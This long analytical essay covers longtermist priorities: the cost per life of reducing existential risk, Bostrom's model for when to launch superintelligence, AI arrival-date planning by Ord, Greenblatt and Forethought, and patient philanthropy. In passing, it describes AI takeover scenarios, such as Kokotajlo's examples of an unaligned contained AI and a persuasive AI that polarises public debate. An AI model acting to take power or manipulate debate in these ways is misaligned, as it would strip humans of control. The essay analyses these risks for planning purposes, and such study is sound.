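Donors face a stricter test than governments do. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calculated both thresholds in 2021. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass a government test at any price below $16.5 trillion, or $5 million for each of 3.3 million American lives. For donors, the same reduction would have to cost less than $234 billion to save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities, even counting lives worldwide.

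Todd thought the first percentage-point reduction in existential risk might cost only $10 billion, since the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities. But the second might cost $100 billion or more, because people do the cheapest and most effective things first. He expected tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to go into this work over the coming decades. A new donor's money would come on top of that, and Todd guessed that a dollar added at that point does a tenth to a hundredth as much good as one in the first billion. He concluded that reducing existential risk could be the top priority even if only present lives count, but that it is clearly the top priority only for people with at least moderate concern for future generations.

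Lifland made a similar case in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). In the discussion under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025), Thornley put the cost of saving a present life by reducing existential risk at about $9,000, on the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, and said the same money would save two people from malaria. Another commenter called this clearly wrong, arguing that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, would save lives for $325 each if it cut the risk by one percentage point.

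| Who made the estimate | What the money is supposed to do | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, first percentage point | $10 billion cuts total risk by 1 point | about $130 |
| Thornley's critic | $26 billion cuts total risk by 1 point | $325 |
| Lifland, AI | $3 billion cuts a 10% risk by a hundredth | about $375 |
| Todd, second percentage point | $100 billion cuts total risk by another point | about $1,300 |
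| GiveWell's charities | Prevent malaria and other diseases | $3,000–5,500 |
| Thornley | About $400 billion cuts total risk by 0.5 points | about $9,000 |
| Lifland, pandemics, cautious figure | $250 billion cuts a 3% risk by a hundredth | about $104,000 |

(Some of these costs per life follow from the estimates by simple division.)

The highest figure is 800 times the lowest, mostly because nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars removes. Thornley accepted that any such calculation has to include a guess. Lifland preferred an estimate of about $1,000 to the cautious pandemic figure, partly because the same work prevents smaller pandemics. All the estimates slightly overstate the value of existential-risk work, since they count people who will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

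Every estimate in the table passes the government's test by a wide margin, so Alexander is right about governments. Whether he is right about donors depends on which estimate is used, and his case weakens as the field grows. MacAskill had predicted this when he warned that the agreement might not last with more money and attention.

### Refuges, better futures and other points of difference

Even a government that followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would skip some measures longtermists want. Their main example is refuges, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge saves hardly any of the people now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists still want refuges because those few survivors could keep a catastrophe from permanently ending humanity's prospects.

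Shulman and Thornley would justify public spending on refuges by what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would pay for moral reasons. Governments already count this for projects such as making buildings accessible to people in wheelchairs. If the average American would give $5 a year to protect the distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. They say longtermists can try to raise that figure by persuasion, but should not press governments to exceed it. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

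They also expect the extra spending to achieve little. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escape destroys humanity, the total risk is 1%. Suppose safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point. Ord does not accept that the longtermist argument goes too far. He thinks that under many moral outlooks, a generation should make great sacrifices to avoid being the one that ends humanity.

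The two outlooks also rank familiar dangers differently. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times more likely than a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a very good way to save people alive today but a less effective way to protect the far future. A longtermist with a fixed budget would move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

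Better-futures work is harder to classify. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argues that existential-risk work does not need longtermism but better-futures work probably does, since most of its benefits come long after everyone now alive has died. Fin Moorhouse, who works on better futures at the research group Forethought, is less sure. He said in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses between projects, because most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

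Timelines explain why he can say this. If AI allows a small group to seize power in the 2030s, people now alive will spend the rest of their lives under its rule, so they have strong reason to prevent it. Even the settlement of other solar systems might begin within decades, but a short-termist has much less reason to care which values guide those settlements in ten thousand years, or whether the settlers take wild animals and their suffering with them. One longtermist in the earlier discussion expected the present overlap to last perhaps a few decades, until governments have paid for the cheap safety measures and only specifically longtermist projects like these remain.

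### How fast to build superintelligence

The gap is widest over how fast to develop AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found longtermism with his early papers on existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked when to launch superintelligence if only people now alive count. He does not think counting only present people is the right moral view all things considered, but he thinks it could be part of a more complete one.

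The first calculation is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

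(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In the next model, waiting makes the launch safer because safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people go on dying at the usual rate. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk and that research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. Over the same year, about 2.5% of people die and miss their 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. The gain and loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

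Someone who counts future generations gets the same two-point gain from waiting but a far smaller loss, because individual deaths don't prevent later generations from existing. Some other catastrophe during the wait could prevent them, but on Ord's figures that risk is about 0.09% a year. Waiting therefore remains worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen below 1%, which takes 30 years.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait if future generations count |
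|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 17 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 30 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 39 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 1% | none | 88 years |

The third column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom left the longtermist analysis for another time, so the last column uses his model but replaces the 2.5% yearly loss of life from waiting with a 0.09% yearly risk of losing the whole future. The longtermist case for a long wait does not depend on safety research keeping up its pace for decades. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, progress is very fast at first and slows to 2% a year after about six years, and a longtermist who starts from a 20% risk should still wait 38 years.

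This fits Bostrom's earlier work, which showed that very long delays can be best for the far future if they lower existential risk. By contrast, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be rational even for humanity as a whole. Binder also noted that it is rational for selfish developers to accept higher risks than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

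These models assume that someone can choose the date and that waiting does no harm in itself. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by driving the work into secret military programmes, requiring an oppressive system of enforcement, or becoming permanent. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. Some longtermists also prefer a late pause. One contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* would choose an international pause in two years over one now, because AI would by then be a much better research assistant. These longtermists may agree with Bostrom on when to pause, but the table suggests they should want a much longer pause than he does.

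Olle Häggström, a mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that the paper leaves out what people actually want. He guessed that few would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and said many care about their descendants. He also thought nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. These are good objections to using the 97% figure to guide policy. They also show how much MacAskill's warning matters, since the figure follows from quite ordinary assumptions once future people are left out.

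The longtermist answer also has a serious downside. About 170,000 people die every day, so some 1.9 billion would die during a 30-year wait, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented many of those deaths.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present harms?

Critics usually accuse longtermists of neglecting AI's present risks, such as biased decisions, misinformation, faked pornography and lost jobs. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts. A House of Lords committee also warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Some critics add that talk of all-powerful AI suits the companies selling it. From the perspective of poorer countries, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*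 objects that wealthy people in the global North are choosing which suffering counts, and points to the misinformation campaigns Kenya has already experienced.

The philosopher Émile Torres, once sympathetic to effective altruism and now among its harshest critics, has long argued that longtermism gives people an excuse to neglect those suffering today. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and warns that the AI company's IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars.

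These critics make at least two claims, one about attention and one about money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

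The doomsday headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who had read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

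In the second experiment, however, people who had read about doomsday rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging by its reported p-value, that result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so reading about doomsday probably distracts people from immediate harms only slightly, if at all.

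*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) takes the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Having people read five headlines once can show how they react within minutes, but not whether years of coverage change what newspapers print, what parliaments debate or what young researchers choose to study.

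The experiments also did not test the claim about money, where it is harder to deny that one cause can take funds from another. A donor who moves $9,000 from malaria prevention to existential risk saves, on average, one present person instead of two if Thornley's estimate is right, or about 28 if his critic is right. A longtermist can make the donation in either case because of everyone who might live later, but a donor who cares only about people now alive has to decide which estimate to believe.

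## Which arrival date to plan for: calculations by Toby Ord and Forethought

Someone who decides to work on AI must also choose which arrival date to prepare for, and the median of their forecast is often a poor choice. In 2026 Toby Ord argued that people in AI safety give up too easily on projects that take five years or more. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, concluded that experienced researchers should prepare for an earlier date than donors should. Others replied that nearly everyone should concentrate on the next few years.

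### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of technological progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. *Broad Timelines* gives two reasons for spreading the probability so widely. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that equally informed people who disagree with them are almost never right. Second, many of these well-informed people are very unsure themselves. Ord thinks a reasonable approach is to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians ranged from 2027 to about 2063.

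Toby Ord kept his median at 2038 in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, but most work can't be checked this way. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Ord also doubted that automated coding would speed up AI research much, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. METR's November report on Anthropic, published after the interview, counts against this last doubt.

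To show what a single date hides, Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast of AI that equals top human experts by US presidential term.

| When AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A policy group that prepared only for the likeliest term would have the wrong plan 65% of the time.

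Ord warns governments not to treat this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. He compares a government that does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't until only crude measures are left. In the interview he added that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

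The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and some of the leading AI companies may be gone after a financial crash. China may have overtaken the West in chips, because American export controls will have encouraged it to build its own industry for 13 years. Unemployment could be above 10%, which might make AI regulation popular. Ord concludes that people who take a 2035 arrival seriously should be less excited about plans tailored to today's politicians and companies, and less willing to compromise their values to please them. He adds that they should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

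### A book that takes five years

Some of the most valuable projects are slow. Ord lists founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research or a PhD, making a major career change, rising through government, and training promising students. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close.

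Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but changed his mind after doing the arithmetic. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publishing delays and a year or more for people to read it. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the book is worthless when AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. So the book is still the better choice if, before that discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project.

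By the same reasoning, a ten-year project would lose a little under half its value on Ord's dates. That loss is large, but people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI. In the interview he added that people give too much weight to regret. Someone whose project AI makes obsolete may feel like a "chump", but that doesn't mean the decision was wrong when they made it.

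The 80% figure depends on Ord's arrival dates. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, with a median of 2030, a book due to take effect in 2031 would lose more than half its value. The 80% figure also leaves out leverage, since it treats a year of influence in 2027 as worth no more than one in 2037. Ord acknowledges that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that for some kinds of work this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

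Ord thinks governments, academics and the wider public should do more to prepare for early AI. But he suspects that the people already working on AI safety are betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on. One commenter thought they were hedging badly, because researchers were studying problems other than alignment as if there were decades to solve them and rarely asked how to solve them if AI came soon. Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving suspects in *Timelines to what?* that the field's split between preparing for early and late AI is about right. None of the three counts how many people are preparing for each.

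### Do early dates have more leverage?

The strongest reply to Ord's essay came from Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster whose views had earlier influenced Kokotajlo's. Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on early AI. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. (This is an earlier milestone than Ord's transformative AI, so the two forecasts are closer than they look.)

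Greenblatt also argued that effort aimed at early dates does more good. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and it is easier to design something useful for a world that still looks like this one. Early arrival is also more dangerous, so he thinks most kinds of work can achieve more. People may think better about concrete, immediate problems than about remote ones. He also expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that in practice work aimed at late AI would be less useful if AI comes early.

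Whether the danger of early arrival is a reason to plan for it depends on how dangerous AI is overall. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney explains that people who consider AI fairly safe may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early arrival. Suppose an optimist gives early AI a 20% chance and late AI an 80% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AI is early and 5% if it is late. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 4, so 60% of the risk comes from the less likely case. A pessimist who puts the risk at 95% if AI is early and 70% if it is late may do better to prepare for the late case, where there is a reasonable chance of success.

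Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, which explains both conclusions. In this model, a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so work changes the probability of success most when success and failure are about equally likely, and hardly changes it when either is nearly certain. For a small amount of work, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk.

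- For the optimist this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if AI is early and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it is late, so work has 4.4 times as much leverage in the early case.
- For the pessimist it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if AI is early and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it is late, so work has 4.4 times as much leverage in the late case.

Two people with the same timeline can therefore reasonably prepare for different dates if one considers AI more dangerous than the other does. Greenblatt acknowledged that this part of his argument depended on his views on risk.

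Delaney lists several other reasons to favour later dates. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years, and a future US administration may be more open to regulation than the present one. Delaney still finds the case for early dates a bit stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. In the invented forecast in the opening section's table, the 30th percentile falls in 2030, two years before the median. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, because people should weigh every date by its probability, and staff at AI companies should prepare for earlier dates than high-school students even if they share a forecast.

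A reader of Delaney's article thought people should do the urgent work now, because if AI comes late, there will still be time for the slow work. This reasoning holds for research that a team could finish in two years whenever it started, but not for movements and international agreements, which have to begin early.

Others worry that acting on early dates does harm if AI comes late. A critic of Greenblatt's comment said that Anthropic and other companies justify working at the forefront of AI by saying that it may arrive soon and that they can help make it safe, and then advance the forefront themselves. In an older discussion, *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, a participant was extremely worried by "plays for variance", gambles that make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. The participant thought these usually attract only people far too sure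 of their dates, because the gain if AI comes soon doesn't make up for the damage if it comes later.

### What survival would be worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

These arguments mostly concern how much anyone can reduce the risk. Taylor and MacAskill's January 2026 note for Forethought also asks how good the future would be if AI did not take over, and whether that depends on the date. They divide the good someone can do into two kinds:

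takeover impact = (reduction in the chance of AI takeover) × (value of the future without a takeover)

trajectory impact = (increase in the value of the future without a takeover) × (chance of avoiding a takeover)

We can picture the expected value of the future as the area of a rectangle whose width is the chance of avoiding a takeover and whose height is the value of the future if we avoid one. Preventing a takeover makes the rectangle wider and better-futures work makes it taller, so each adds more area when the other dimension is already large.

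The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Taylor and MacAskill expect that if automation comes later, AI will improve more gradually afterwards, giving governments more warning and perhaps the help of AI they can control. The world would also have 8 or 18 more years of science and philosophy to draw on. But they think a later date would probably give authoritarian governments, above all China's, control of more of the future. People would also spend longer at risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war before superintelligence could help prevent them.

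To estimate the height of the rectangle, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. To reach such a future, humanity must pass four tests after avoiding an AI takeover. First, no group of fewer than 20 people can end up controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe can end or badly damage civilisation. Third, enough of the people with power must have values that would lead to a good future if they thought those values through. Fourth, those people must do that thinking, without fixing their values too early, and must be able to strike bargains with people who want different things. Each author estimated the probability of passing each test, assuming that humanity had passed the earlier ones.

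| Chance of passing each test | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
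| All four multiplied | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The published totals match these to within rounding, except for Taylor's 2045 figure. The note gives it as 0.14, but the four percentages multiply to about 0.157, so either the total or one of the percentages is wrong.

Both authors think survival is worth most if AI comes in 2035. The figures also show how much more effective work has to be in 2027 to make up for this. If R is the number of percentage points by which someone could cut the risk of takeover, then on Taylor's published totals work aimed at 2027 has more leverage when

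R(2027) × 0.21 > R(2035) × 0.27,

which means that R(2027) must be more than 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times R(2035), or 29% larger. MacAskill's totals give 0.068/0.044, or about 1.54, so he needs a 54% larger reduction. (Without rounding the totals first, the thresholds are 31% and 56%.) Taylor's mistake affects only the comparison with 2045. According to the note, someone would need to achieve a 93% larger reduction in 2045 than in 2035 to make the later date the better target. With the corrected total, 75% is enough.

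### How much depends on China

One reader objected to the assumption that authoritarian countries will control more of the future if AI comes late, because the note hardly explains why the United States should lose its lead. Taylor and MacAskill do give some reasons. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and a later surge in AI may depend more on producing huge numbers of chips, which would favor China because it is good at expanding industry. But no one can turn reasons like these into a reliable probability for 2045. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones on one index, and it suspected that the true gap was larger. This makes a Chinese lead in 2027 unlikely, but it is weak evidence about 2045.

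Readers can test the assumption using Taylor's working. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over every other country if AI comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks a Chinese lead would have about a 50% chance of bringing extreme concentration of power. For the United States, Taylor puts the chance of a decisive lead at 85%, 55% and 35% in the same years, and the chance that such a lead would bring extreme concentration at 22%, 10% and 7%. For 2027 this gives 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or a 24% chance of extreme concentration and a 76% chance of avoiding it, which matches the table.

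If China's chance stays at 10% in all three cases and the United States gains what China loses, the first row rises to about 88% for 2035 and 90% for 2045. The totals become 0.30 and 0.19, so 2035 is still well ahead. The later date catches up, with a total of 0.31, only if the last two rows also stop getting worse after 2035. China affects those rows too, since both authors are less hopeful about the values of the people in charge after a Chinese victory. But the note describes many of the numbers there as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill mentions one possible advantage of a Chinese victory. After AGI, ideas might spread that are so persuasive and harmful that only a state with tight control over information could keep them out.

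Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough and say that many of its simplifying assumptions are too strong. They also say that, before doing the exercise, they expected the future to go better the later AI came. They think a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They want readers to take away that the value of survival may depend on the date, which is correct whatever the numbers are. But if small changes in guesses can reorder the dates, a threshold of 29% or 54% is not much of an obstacle to someone who thinks, as Levin does, that their work has about three times as much leverage in the early case.

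### Different dates for researchers, donors and better-futures work

Whether someone can exceed the threshold depends on what they can contribute. According to Forethought, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably can, so they should prepare for early AI. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and few others will have had time to take the danger seriously. By 2035, there would be less risk left to remove and many more people working on it.

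For donors, the note recommends dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Money can also grow through investment or recruitment while donors wait. Effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. If AI improves more gradually in 2035, donors may also have a long period in which they can pay for AI researchers that have roughly human ability and remain under human control. Human experts are hard to find, but a donor could buy as many copies of a good AI researcher as the budget allowed.

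Better-futures work probably has the most leverage if AI comes in ten years or more, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover. The effect may be modest. Suppose the risk of takeover is 40% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. The same improvement in the future then counts for one and a half times as much if AI comes late, because the chance of avoiding takeover is 90% rather than 60%. That advantage disappears if the people working on the improvement lose a third or more of their influence while they wait. Taylor and MacAskill think influence probably will decline, because AI safety researchers are now close to the leading companies and would have less access to a government project, especially a Chinese one. They don't know whether better knowledge and more resources would make up for this, so they recommend 2045 only tentatively. Greenblatt found the case for better-futures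 work the most appealing argument for later dates, but he doubted both that the work has more leverage then and that it deserves a large share of the effort.

MacAskill's numbers also help explain why he works on better futures. For 2027 his total is 0.044, so cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.044 points of value. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, raising the value of the surviving future by one point adds 0.8 points, or 18 times as much. With Taylor's total, it adds about four times as much as cutting the risk by one point. Raising the value by one point might be far harder than cutting the risk by one point, and nobody has measured how hard either is.

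### Which event should a timeline count down to?

All these calculations depend on choosing an event after which a plan no longer helps. Ord chose transformative AI because he wants to know the deadline for solving alignment. A commenter objected that his examples of transformative AI are vague and could happen years apart, and that people may never agree on when AI has become able to take over from humanity. Ord replied that a precise milestone would be less useful. He said that if forecasters predict when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs, they end up arguing about how hard the last 1% are, and still have to work out what the answer means for alignment.

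An older proposal is to plan for the date when it becomes too late to change course. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this date may come years before any AI controls the world. In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon release their own. In another, companies earn so much from weaker AI that slowing it down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that people no longer consider warnings. A career plan that produces its results after any of these points is too late, even if people are still nominally in charge.

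Critics replied that people lose influence gradually, and may have lost some of it long ago, so the name doesn't fit any single day. Kokotajlo had mentioned this possibility at the end of the article. Levin's calculation from the opening section accounts for this better, because it spreads the most important decisions over many years. Levin used figures that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, which place 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% between 2029 and 2032, 20% between 2033 and 2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for automated research, because people will make some of the most important decisions, including how to use AI if they survive, after AI can do the research.

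With Levin's leverage weights, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Levin adapted the weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, so they are based on opinion. But they show how leaving out leverage affects Ord's calculation. A book begun in March 2026 would take effect in March 2031. If importance is even within each period, 71% of it would still lie ahead without the leverage weights, which is close to Ord's 80%, but only 43% would with them. The book would then have to be 2.3 times as good as a project that takes effect at once, compared with 1.25 times under Ord's figure. It might well meet that higher threshold, but many books that meet Ord's would not.

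*Enough about AI timelines* argues that most new forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, and that a plan that every small revision would overturn is probably too fragile to pursue. It also complains that people almost never define timelines by the actions still open to them, a problem that Levin's approach partly addresses. The point about small revisions seems right, since moving a median by six months would change few of the choices in this section. Larger differences, such as the one between Ord's dates and the *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts, can change them.

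### One researcher and one donor

Forethought set probability aside to concentrate on leverage, but people making a real choice have to consider both. Suppose a researcher and a donor both accept the invented forecast from the opening section and use Taylor's figures for the value of survival. The researcher can start immediately and uses Levin's weights. Compared with the middle case, she expects to reduce the risk of takeover three times as much in the early case and a third as much in the late one. The donor expects a grant to do twice as much in the middle case as in the early one, because there is time to spend it well.

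| | By 2029 | 2030–2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Value of survival | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 |
| Researcher's effect on the risk | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Researcher's expected impact** | **0.176** | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| Donor's effect on the risk | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Donor's expected impact** | 0.059 | **0.227** | 0.071 |

(Each expected impact is the product of the three numbers above it for that person. The units are arbitrary, so the researcher's results are not comparable with the donor's.)

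The researcher should prepare for AI by 2029 and the donor for AI in the 2030s, although they differ only in what they can contribute. Taylor's threshold of 1.29 is no longer high enough for the researcher, because AI in the 2030s is also one and a half times as likely as AI by 2029. Early work must now reduce the risk about 1.9 times (1.5 × 1.29) as much as work for the 2030s, and the researcher's early work reduces it three times as much.

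Ord's dates change the answer. He gives roughly a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029 and a 40% chance between then and 2038, so early work would have to reduce the risk about five times as much. The researcher's expected impact would be 0.063 from working on the early case and 0.108 from working on the middle one. But this assumes that early work is useless if AI comes later, which Greenblatt denies. If early work does half as much good in the middle case as work designed for that case, its expected impact rises by 0.054 to 0.117, slightly more than the alternative. For a researcher with Ord's dates, the choice therefore depends on how useful early work would be if AI came later, which nobody has measured.

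The donor has less reason to switch. A donor persuaded by the latest forecasts from the *AI 2027* team might give the early case a 60% chance and the middle case 25%. The donor's expected impact would then be 0.126 from planning for early AI and 0.135 from planning for AI in the 2030s, so even this donor should lean slightly towards the later date.

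## Give now or invest: patient funds and the new AI wealth

Donors who plan for AI in the 2030s, as Forethought's calculations suggest they should, must still decide whether to give now or invest and give later. Some longtermists used to recommend waiting for decades or centuries. Because of short AI timelines, the dispute is now largely about the next few years, and shares in AI companies have raised the sums involved from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions.

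### Why a patient donor might wait

The economist Philip Trammell made the best-known case for patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money now to give more, or give better, later. His 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, starts from compound interest. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 in a century and $17 million in two centuries.

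A bigger fund does no more good if the cost of doing good rises at the same rate. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) therefore compares the interest rate with the yearly rise in that cost. Part of the interest rate compensates people for waiting, which most dislike. A donor who cares equally about people at every date doesn't mind waiting, so that part of the return is a free gain. Trammell thought learning was an even stronger reason to wait, because nobody can yet forecast the long-run effects of a gift well, and someone who gives in 2060 may know far better which gifts help.

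*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) gives patient funders a further reason to invest. It shows that when other funders of the same cause are impatient, patient funders often do best to invest everything for a long time. Roughly, the impatient funders will pay for the early work anyway, so patient money does more good once theirs has run down.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objected that poor people given the money today could put it in an index fund themselves and earn the same return. Most would presumably spend it instead, which suggests it is worth more to them now. This is a good objection to saving to fight poverty, but a weaker one to saving for work on existential risk, because most of the people who would benefit from that work haven't been born and can't receive anything today.

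### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, launched a fund based on these ideas in 2021 with $1 million. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* calls it "an emergency fund for humanity" and says the best moment to spend may be centuries away. Until an exceptional opportunity appears, the managers keep the money in a low-cost global index fund and give away less than 1% of it a year. Once the fund reaches $10 million, they will consider a wider range of investments. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* says the fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

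In November 2026 the fund held about $3.2 million. Its three listed grants, one a year since 2023, total just under $10,000. The latest gave METR $5,393 to measure how fast AI's abilities are growing, partly to inform decisions about timing.

Trammell sits on the fund's management committee and does not appear to have published any change of advice because of AI. The fund's strategy is still to wait, and Founders Pledge called 2025 "a quiet year". That is hard to reconcile with the AGI dates that people working on existential risk give in surveys. If half of the leaders at the 2026 Summit expect AGI by 2033, a fund meant for extraordinary moments ought to explain what it is waiting for. Its choice has little practical effect, though, because $3.2 million would be a very small addition to AI safety funding.

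### A test for waiting

A later gift does more good than a gift today if this product is greater than 1:

(growth of the money) × (chance that nobody loses or diverts it) × (how good later opportunities are compared with today's) × (chance that it is not too late)

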